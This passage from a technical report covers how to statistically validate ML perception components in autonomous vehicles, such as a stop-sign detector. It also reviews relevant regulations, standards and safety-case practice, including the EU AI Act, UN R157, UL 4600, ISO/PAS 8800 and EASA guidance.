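The limit is not absurd, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets it still has about a 10% probability of at least one such failure over 30 years of service. Littlewood and Strigini therefore looked for other evidence that might replace the missing hours of testing, but found each kind too weak. Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns. In one command and control system, total testing had to increase nearly twelvefold to raise the mean time to failure from 289 to 1,054 units of running time. A development method's perfect record is also weak evidence. After ten successes in ten projects, an observer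 who began with no opinion should give the next project only an 11/12 probability of success.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still considered the argument valid. They denied having set a fixed numerical limit, because what testers can show depends on the system and the available evidence. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt then became whether the test software was trustworthy and judged each result correctly.

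For learned perception, the National Academies contrast a 5% error rate, which is excellent for image classification on ImageNet, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ expected of critical subsystems. They call the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because one mislabeled image does not necessarily make the car fail. A tracker and a second sensor can compensate for many such errors, but developers then have to test how well they do so.

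### Frames that repeat one another

The formula assumes independent samples, which neighbouring video frames are not. For frames grouped by approach, statisticians use an *effective sample size*:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) · ρ)

Here *m* is the number of frames per approach and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same approach. Sixty frames from two approaches, with ρ = 0.9, provide about as much information as 2.2 independent images. If a detector finds the sign in both of two independent images, the result shows with 95% confidence only that it finds more than 22% of signs.

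Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe dependence between successive runs by the probability that software fails when its previous run failed. Suppose a detector misses 5% of frames overall, but misses 95% of the frames that follow a miss. Its misses then come in runs of 20 frames on average. A test that requires 59 consecutive frames without a miss would stop this detector about 19 times out of 20 if its misses were independent, but with this dependence the detector passes about 82% of the time.

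The 102,000 images therefore have to come from 102,000 separate approaches, preferably to different signs. Rare combinations are much harder to collect. If a combination occurs at one sign in a million, a fleet must pass about 59 million signs to record it 59 times. This would take 1,000 cars about eight years if each passed 20 stop signs a day.

### Unrepresentative conditions and wrong labels

The result also applies only to the conditions the sample represents. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a program's reliability varies considerably between users, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure measured in one environment into one for another. Reweighting helps only with conditions the test includes.

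The zero-failure test also becomes easier to pass when annotators make the same mistakes as the detector. Suppose a detector misses 5% of signs and the annotators overlook half of the signs it misses. The recorded miss rate is then about 2.6%, and the detector passes the 59-image test about 22% of the time, instead of 5% with correct labels. Stricter requirements need more accurate labels because the larger tests still allow no misses. In a test of 24,000 signs, an annotation error rate of one in 1,000 produces about 24 wrong labels, so reviewers would have to check each apparent miss by hand.

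### Counting what is known before the test

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and *Bayesian inference* lets them use that knowledge. They describe their beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, the *prior*, and update it with the test results. When failures are rare, the updated estimate depends heavily on the prior, and few engineers can justify a fully specified one.

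Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for less. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, an assessor states only a partial belief, for example 90% confidence that a car meets its engineering goal. The method then searches all priors consistent with this belief for the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. If there are no failures, the worst prior assumes that a good car only just meets its goal ε and a bad car is only slightly worse than the claimed rate *p*, so that the two are as hard as possible to tell apart. For small rates, this leads to

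*n* ≥ ln( C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ) ) / (*p* − ε)

where θ is the prior confidence that the car meets the goal. Zhao and colleagues set the goal at a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. To claim with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as humans, an assessor with θ = 0.9 needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With θ = 0.1, the requirement is 476 million. The two methods agree when θ is just under 50%.

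For one combination of conditions, the method reduces the number of images needed to test the stop-sign detector from 59 to 17 if the assessor is already 90% confident that the miss rate is at most 0.5%. All 1,728 combinations would then take about 29,000 images. But the assessor needs separate evidence for that confidence in each combination. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, that engineers can verify by established methods, but a learned detector offers no such basis for confidence.

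After failures, the conservative method can require many more miles than the alternatives. Suppose a fleet has had 43 deaths and its operator wants to claim a fatality rate 20% below that of human drivers. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, the claim takes 6.4 billion miles. With the conservative method and θ = 0.9, it takes 78.9 billion. In the worst case this method allows, a car that meets the goal is almost perfect, so 43 deaths are strong evidence that this car does not meet it. Zhao and colleagues compare these figures with 4.97 billion miles from the RAND study, but that is the distance cars 20% safer than humans would need to support the easier claim that they are safer at all.

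Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that incomplete failure records can make such an assessment too optimistic. They consider a monitor that allows or overrides the car's plan, and can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger. Until the monitor fails, the number of correct decisions needed for 95% confidence is the same whether or not the log distinguishes the two errors. After one failure, the number may differ completely. If the log identifies the failure as a false alarm, an assessor who has assumed only a minimum total failure rate can never regain 95% confidence. The worst case allowed by that assumption is that a good monitor never raises false alarms, so a single false alarm proves that this monitor is not good. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the assessor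 knows less about what went wrong but can regain 95% confidence after enough further correct decisions.

The assessor can avoid the permanent loss of confidence by assuming a minimum rate for each kind of error, if evidence supports that minimum. The example otherwise has little in common with perception, because its target is about one failure in ten billion decisions. Salako and Muhammad concede that successive decisions are only approximately independent, and they do not model uncertain labels.

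### After a software update

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same, but developers update cars regularly. An update that fixes one fault may introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no upper limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability. Evidence from the old version applies to the new one only to the extent that engineers can argue that the new one is no worse.

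Zhao and colleagues put numbers on this. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles without a death that support the claim of human-level safety under their strong prior belief. The new version then needs the following distance to support the same claim:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

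With a doubt of 1%, the new version therefore needs more than a quarter of the original mileage. With a doubt of 80%, it needs more miles than the old version did, because the assessor no longer has strong direct grounds for believing that it meets the engineering goal. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city and the doubt concerns the roads.

Unlike a fleet operator, the developers of a detector can run a new version on the stored test images overnight, but every reuse weakens the test. If 20 versions each miss 5% of signs and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes the 59-image test is 63%. Real versions resemble one another, so the chance is probably lower, but a team that keeps retraining until the test succeeds cannot claim 95% confidence unless the final version also passes on fresh images.

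### Making rare failures more common

In simulation, testers can use *importance sampling*: they test difficult conditions more often than they occur in traffic and correct for this afterwards. The correction is the same reweighting used for distribution shift, but here engineers create the shift deliberately. Suppose one approach in 1,000 takes place in dense fog, where the detector misses 2% of signs. A fleet would need five million approaches to record 100 misses in fog. If half of the simulated approaches are in fog, 10,000 are enough, and each of these misses gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002.

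The saving depends on knowing how often fog occurs. If the true share is three in 1,000 rather than the assumed one in 1,000, the estimated risk from fog is too low by a factor of three. The simulated fog must also affect the detector as real fog does. Salako and Muhammad note that accelerated methods typically need fully specified priors, detailed data or validated simulation models. A condition that nobody has programmed never appears, however many miles the simulator runs. By 2020, Waymo had already simulated more than 10 billion miles, according to Zhao and colleagues, so the number of tests was no longer the main obstacle.

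### Extrapolating from near misses

Testers can also extrapolate from near misses. For each approach, they record the margin, meaning how far before the last safe braking point the detector recognised the sign, and fit a curve to the smallest margins. Suppose the margin is below 20 metres in 1% of approaches and below 15 metres in 0.1%, and the share keeps falling tenfold with every five metres. The margin would then be below zero in about one approach in a million. Testing 10,000 approaches might seem enough to support that estimate.

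The estimate is very sensitive to the shape of the curve. A common formula for the share of these small margins that fall short of 20 metres by more than *y* is

(1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. As ξ approaches zero, the formula gives the tenfold steps above. With ξ = 0.1 and the same σ, the probability of a negative margin is about 15 times higher. But among 10,000 approaches, the two curves predict about 10 and 13 margins below 15 metres, a difference too small to tell them apart.

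Extrapolation also assumes that failures are more extreme versions of near misses. This is plausible for fog, which gradually reduces the distance at which a detector recognises a sign, but much less plausible for a sticker that makes the detector misidentify the sign at every distance. Littlewood and Strigini rejected assumptions of continuity for conventional software because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than too much of some identifiable stress. The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 mentions extreme value theory only for estimating how large a change a network can withstand, and restricts that method to comparing models.

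### Weighting by use

A reliability model can combine test results from different conditions by weighting the failure rate in each condition by that condition's share of use, as in the day-and-night example. Engineers call these shares the *operational profile*. Testers can then concentrate on the conditions that contribute most to the overall failure rate. The method assumes that the profile is right and that the failure rate within each condition is stable. It also permits a high miss rate in a rare condition, which a requirement on every combination would not.

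Other reliability models predict how the failure rate changes over time. ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), an outline for a proposed standard, describes a study that fitted several such models to data from self-driving test cars. One model suited the data from Waymo and Cruise, another the data from Pony AI, and a third the data from Zoox. The study counted a failure whenever the test driver took over or had to. The trend in takeovers may differ from the trend in dangerous errors, so these fits are a weak basis for safety claims. Zhao and colleagues consider such predictions useful for planning but advise against basing safety decisions directly on them.

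### Two sensors that fail together

Redundancy seems to reduce the amount of testing the most. If a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 10,000 and their failures are independent, they both miss the same obstacle once in 100 million encounters. Testers could then check each sensor on about 30,000 obstacles instead of the pair on 300 million.

A common cause, like the low sun that blinded the two cameras, invalidates this calculation. If a shared cause produces just 1% of each sensor's misses, both sensors fail together at least once in a million encounters. A test with 30,000 obstacles would almost certainly not reveal this. If the sensors never failed together in that test, the result would show only that they fail together less than once in 10,000 encounters.

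Sensors or programs can also fail together without a shared defect, because some inputs are difficult for all of them. Littlewood and Strigini made this argument about software that separate teams had written for the same task. If *d* is the probability that a version fails on a given input, two independently developed versions both fail with probability

E[*d*²] = E[*d*]² + Var(*d*)

The last term is the variance of the difficulty across inputs. For example, two detectors might each miss 0.1% of easy signs and 9.1% of difficult ones, where a tenth of all signs are difficult. Each detector misses 1% of signs overall, but both miss the same sign in 0.083% of cases, about eight times the rate expected if their misses were independent.

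In experiments cited by Littlewood and Strigini, using several versions of a program improved reliability, though much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Sensors based on different physics may well do better than programs written for the same task. But to quantify the improvement, developers have to estimate how often the sensors fail together, and measuring that directly requires the hundreds of millions of encounters they hoped to avoid.

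### What robotaxi mileage can establish

Robotaxi fleets have now driven far enough to answer some of these questions. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Waymo has driven more than 100 million autonomous miles, which is enough to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers, but not its death rate. Even 100 million miles without a death would show with 95% confidence only that the death rate is below about 3 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's report. At the human rate, a fleet would have about 77 reported injuries over the same distance, so half as many would clearly be a bigger difference than chance would explain.

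A comparison with human drivers requires a suitable baseline. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, criticises comparing robotaxis in low-risk conditions with human averages that include high-risk conditions. It also criticises comparing selected crashes, such as those that led to paid insurance claims, with broader crash counts, and adds that average rates can hide concentrations of risk.

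Tesla's 9 billion miles exceed the 8.8 billion that Kalra and Paddock calculated are needed to estimate the death rate to within 20%. But people supervised that driving, so the record reflects the driver and the software together. Mileage also accumulates over many software versions. If a fleet drove 100 million miles, split equally among 20 releases, the latest release would have only five million.

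Crash statistics are even less informative about perception, because a missed sign need not lead to a crash. Recordings of the same driving can be more informative. At 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles, 100 million miles contain 20 million approaches. A condition that affects one approach in 10,000 would appear about 2,000 times. If the detector missed none of those signs and the approaches were independent, that would be enough to show a miss rate below one in 670 for that condition. To count the misses, engineers could compare the detector's output with an up-to-date map.

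## What standards and regulators ask for

Regulators have to decide whether to approve an automated machine before its fleet has driven enough miles to show whether it is safe enough. Most of the main rules on AI, cars and aircraft require developers to choose their own thresholds and justify them to an assessor. Few set a minimum score that every perception component must reach.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

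The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many that serve as safety components of regulated products. *Article 15* requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment.

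Providers must declare the system's accuracy, and the metric they used, in the instructions for use. This helps buyers, but Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require competitors to use the same metric. It also lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, although these leave the detector unchanged and count as resilience in the four-domain model. A provider could therefore address the robustness requirement by improving the fallback instead of the detector. The requirement to be "as resilient as possible" has no clear limit either, because engineers can always add another sensor.

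In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) object that Article 15 sets general objectives without parameters, metrics or thresholds. Like Freiesleben and Grote, they argue that a robustness claim means little until somebody specifies what has to stay stable and under which changes. Both depend on how the system is used. A filter that selects videos for children needs high precision, because showing one harmful video is worse than hiding several good ones. A shoplifting detector may need high recall if its operators can tolerate false alerts.

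For this reason, Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for terms and principles, more detailed standards for each field, and a shared collection of tests and benchmarks that providers can add to, rather than one threshold for all systems. For stop-sign detectors, a field-specific standard could specify which fog densities to test and how to count missed signs. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms with those of machine learning research.

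Some vagueness is hard to avoid in a law that covers both exam grading and medical devices. To reduce this vagueness, Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it sets no deadline for them.

### Late standards and postponed dates

The missing detail should come from harmonised standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these translate legal requirements into technical specifications and help providers demonstrate compliance. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing most of them.

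By July 2026, JTC 21 had published a standard on quality management, EN 18286. Its standards on risk management, datasets, cybersecurity and the evaluation of computer vision were still drafts, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), a listing from Serbia's standards body, describes the draft prEN 18229-2 as covering accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, that number was used for a draft on transparency, and accuracy has since received its own draft, prEN 18229-4 (CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*). The Luxembourg data sheet lists no separate draft on robustness, but it names only the major projects, so one may well be under way.

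To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that these standards could skip the final vote if the earlier consultation was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says JTC 21 will then deal with any comments in the next version. The first edition of a standard may therefore contain problems that reviewers already pointed out.

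The delay also moved the law's own deadlines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites late standards as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, gives these dates:

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
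|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Products already on the market get further relief. According to Cooley, a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new obligations until it significantly changes the design. For perception software, this raises the question of whether retraining counts as a significant design change, since it can change a detector's behaviour considerably without changing the hardware or the network's structure.

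### Machinery, cars and aircraft

Article 15 applies directly to only some safety-critical products. The AI Act divides existing product laws into two lists. For products covered by the first, such as toys and medical devices, the high-risk requirements apply alongside the product law. The second list contains the approval laws for cars and aircraft. Only a few provisions of the Act apply to these products, and the high-risk requirements reach manufacturers through later rules for their sector.

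A carmaker therefore does not have to prove to an AI Act assessor that its stop-sign detector complies with Article 15. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, a summary by the transport partnership ERTICO, gives vehicle safety components as an example of products that face high-risk obligations from August 2028, but it seems to overlook the separate treatment of vehicles.

The Omnibus also moved machinery to the second list. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, requires the Commission to add equivalents of the AI Act's high-risk requirements to machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A manufacturer of self-driving forklifts would then have to meet a version of Article 15 in the machinery rules. Until specific standards exist for machinery, manufacturers can rely on the harmonised standards for the AI Act.

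The Omnibus added nearly identical sentences to seven articles of the civil aviation regulation, requiring the Commission to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes rules on AI safety components under those articles. This gives aviation regulators more freedom than the machinery provision, under which the new requirements must reflect those of the AI Act.

The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component. An AI system performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. This covers a forklift camera that stops the vehicle for pedestrians, but not a route planner that only saves time. Cooley adds that functions like route planning are exempt from the high-risk rules only if their failure poses no risk to health or safety. Without this condition, a provider could avoid the rules by describing a dangerous function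 as a convenience.

### Rules for automated driving

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and may ask the driver to take over. It contains some of the few fixed numbers in this field. A system that drives at up to 60 km/h must be able to detect vehicles at least 46 metres ahead. When a slower car cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds

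*v* / (2 · 6) + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula allows a delay of 0.35 seconds, followed by braking at 6 m/s². At a difference of 30 km/h, the limit is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of about 8.7 metres. If the other car cuts in closer than that, the formula does not require the system to avoid it.

An approval authority can check this requirement on a test track, and the same limit applies to every manufacturer. But the formula covers only one manoeuvre, and a few successful track tests provide little evidence of how often the perception component fails to detect a car in traffic. For everything else, the regulation relies on a general duty to avoid foreseeable and preventable collisions, supported by an audit of the manufacturer's safety work.

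EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, gives an indicative overall risk level of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that no unreasonable risk remains. By the rule of three, supporting the indicative figure with driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or almost three and a half years for a fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night. In practice, manufacturers have to combine mileage with simulation, track tests and argument.

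The UN has also drafted a general regulation on automated driving, with a vote planned for June 2026. The draft combines tests with a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring of vehicles in use.

Two voluntary standards describe how to build a safety argument. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing and validating automated driving systems. UL 4600, first published in the United States in 2020, requires an autonomous product to have an independently assessed safety case. The standard lists topics the case has to cover but sets no pass mark for driving performance. It also requires indicators that show whether the argument still holds in operation. For example, if the developer assumed in the safety case that the system would miss one stop sign in 8,000, and fleet records show that it misses one in 2,000, the developer has to revise the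 case even if nobody has been hurt.

### Standards for the AI component

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026. On 16 March, it abandoned its first plan for a successor, a second part on general requirements that would have been another Publicly Available Specification. On 7 October, it registered two new projects, ISO/AWI 8800-1 on definitions and concepts and ISO/AWI 8800-2 on general requirements. Both are meant to become full International Standards, which need broader agreement than a Publicly Available Specification.

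Part 2 will contain requirements that apply to any AI technology, and later parts can add more specific ones, for example for machine learning. Neither of the first two parts is therefore likely to set a pass mark for stop-sign detectors. *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, two technical reports that DIN, the German standards body, lists as begun in June 2026, may offer more practical help. Technical reports inform developers but impose no requirements. The 2024 specification remains current until a successor appears.

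The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 lets developers set the values of robustness thresholds. A final version is awaiting approval.

A third document, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024), covers functional safety across industries. It describes the risks of using AI in safety functions and possible countermeasures, such as a supervisor that keeps the AI's commands within safe limits. Where existing safety standards do not fit a learned component, the report divides the component's realisation into three stages and discusses how to derive acceptance criteria for them. As with other technical reports, a product cannot comply with it. The planned ISO/IEC TS 22440 series has the same main title and is apparently the follow-up. As a technical specification, it could contain requirements, but Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July 2026.

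### Learning assurance in aviation

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. Conventional aviation software has to be traceable from each requirement to the code. Since nobody writes the parameters of a neural network by hand, EASA asks for *learning assurance* instead. For a model that finds the runway in camera images, the applicant would define the operational design domain (ODD), show that the data represents it, document the training, and test the trained model. The applicant would then have to verify the model again after converting it for the aircraft's computer.

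EASA also asks applicants to quantify how well the model will perform on new data, but it sets no minimum score. The numerical targets come from the safety assessment of the whole aircraft, such as the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Applicants must therefore derive a minimum score for the model from those targets, which is the same difficulty carmakers face.

In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed rules on trustworthy AI, which would also apply the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems to aviation. SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have been preparing a joint process standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It is meant to do for learned components what DO-178C does for conventional software. Its first version concentrates on models that stop learning before they enter service, so the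 aircraft flies with the same parameters that the applicant tested.

| Rule or standard | What the developer must show | Who checks it | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy and robustness, and as much resilience as possible | The provider or an outside body, depending on the product | None |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | The car avoids defined collisions and other preventable ones | Approval authority | Fixed limits for some manoeuvres and for detection range |
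| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No unreasonable risk | Approval authority | One death per 10 million hours, as an indication |
| UL 4600 | A sound safety case | Independent assessor | The developer's own |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No unreasonable risk from AI errors | An assessor or customer | The developer's own |
| EASA guidance | Learning assurance and a safety assessment | EASA | Failure limits for the aircraft, none for the model |

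### A safety case for the stop-sign detector

A safety case breaks down a general claim, such as "the detector is safe enough for this car", into smaller claims that evidence can support. A test result supports a claim only if someone also explains why the test is relevant. Hawkins develops the argument for the stop-sign detector in five fragments, one after each stage of the work:

| Stage | Figures | What the argument must explain |
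|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres | Why this keeps missed stop signs to a tolerable number |
| Requirements for the model | mAP of at least 0.90 | Why this score ensures detection, few false signs and accurate positions |
| Data | About 52,000 images in 43 classes | Why German photographs and generated rain suit a car in the UK |
| Model | Scores of many candidates on internal test data | Why the chosen model has the best balance of errors |
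| Verification | mAP of 0.90 up to haze level 0.5 | Why artificial haze represents the fog the car will meet |

The fragments depend on one another. If the verification team measures an mAP of 0.93, the model meets its requirement of 0.90, but the result is little evidence of safety unless someone has shown that 0.90 is enough to prevent missed signs. An error in the second fragment therefore weakens the evidence in the fifth, however carefully the team tested the model.

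Choosing a model also takes both measurement and judgement. Hawkins describes developers who start from a network built for a self-driving truck, because the driving scenes are similar, and train many candidates from it. They discard those that fail the requirements and choose a *Pareto optimal* model, one where no other candidate has fewer errors of one kind without having more of another. Suppose model A misses signs in 4% of frames and reports false signs in 1%, B has rates of 2% and 3%, and C has 5% and 2%. C is worse than A on both counts, but A and B are both Pareto optimal. To choose between them, the developers must consider what the car does after each error. The object database can compensate for a single missed frame, whereas a false sign may cause needless braking.

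An assessor could question both steps. A truck's camera usually sits higher than a car's, and the experiments by Bader and colleagues suggest that camera position can matter a great deal. The winning model's score on the internal test data is also likely to be too high, because the developers used that data to choose the model from many candidates. The separate verification dataset protects against this.

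Hawkins describes the result as a "compelling safety assurance argument", although he presents only one iteration and expects real projects to repeat each stage. Several steps in the example are still weak, especially those from mAP to positions in metres and from haze to fog. A careful assessor would probably reject the case in this form or ask for more evidence, but one who mainly checked that each document existed might accept it.

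### Fixed thresholds or project-specific arguments

Supporters of fixed thresholds want to avoid this dependence on the assessor. If every carmaker has to pass the same test, buyers can compare the results and an authority can refuse approval without winning an argument about methodology. Small companies also know in advance what they have to achieve. If approval depends on arguments instead, a large manufacturer can employ specialists to defend a lenient threshold against an authority with a much smaller staff.

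However, a fixed threshold can become a target. If the authority published the haze formula it used for testing, developers could train their detectors on that formula and raise their scores without improving performance in real fog. A single threshold also suits some cars better than others, because the tolerable miss rate depends on how many stop signs a car passes. Regulations can also take years to change, while developers may change their sensors and models every few months.

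Project-specific arguments can account for the route, the speed and the fallback. Their main weakness is that developers write them to show that the system is safe. The engineer Nancy Leveson has warned that this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. A team convinced that its detector handles fog may quickly accept a favourable haze test but look for flaws in an unfavourable one. Leveson prefers analyses that set out to find how the system could cause harm. Defenders of safety cases reply that a good case includes such an analysis and states the strongest objections to its own claims. This is a fair description of a good case, but it does not ensure that developers will write one or that assessors will notice if they have not.

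Fixed thresholds and safety cases both rely on judgement. A committee that sets a fixed threshold decides once what is safe enough for every product, so a mistake would affect all of them, whereas a developer's mistake in a safety case would affect only one product. Fixed thresholds suit situations that are much the same for every car, such as a slower vehicle cutting in on a motorway. They suit perception components less well because the tolerable error rate depends heavily on the tracker, the other sensors and the car's speed.

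Regulators could also set a standard test and let developers choose and justify their own pass marks. For example, they could require every developer to report the share of approaches in which its car recognises a stop sign in time to stop, in fog with 50 metres of visibility. An assessor could then see if one car missed signs ten times as often as its competitors. This would provide much of the comparability of a fixed threshold without assuming that one limit suits every design.

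### How well assessors judge safety cases

Relying on project-specific arguments makes sense only if assessors can recognise a bad one, and there is little controlled evidence on how often they do. The best-known failure involved a British Nimrod, a military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40% of the hazards "open", yet the Ministry of Defence and its independent adviser let the case through.

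This shows that independent review can fail even when the gaps are visible in the documents. It does not show how often that happens, and accident investigations tend to find the bad cases. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and focus them on the main risks. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that their writers would not begin by assuming safety.

Some researchers have tried to make assessment less subjective by calculating how much confidence an argument deserves. Graydon and Holloway, of NASA, examined a dozen such methods in 2017 and found that they could produce implausible results. So even if the calculated confidence in the stop-sign argument were 95%, the assessor would still have to check whether haze resembles fog. A more direct test would be to give several assessors the same safety case with planted errors and count how many each finds.
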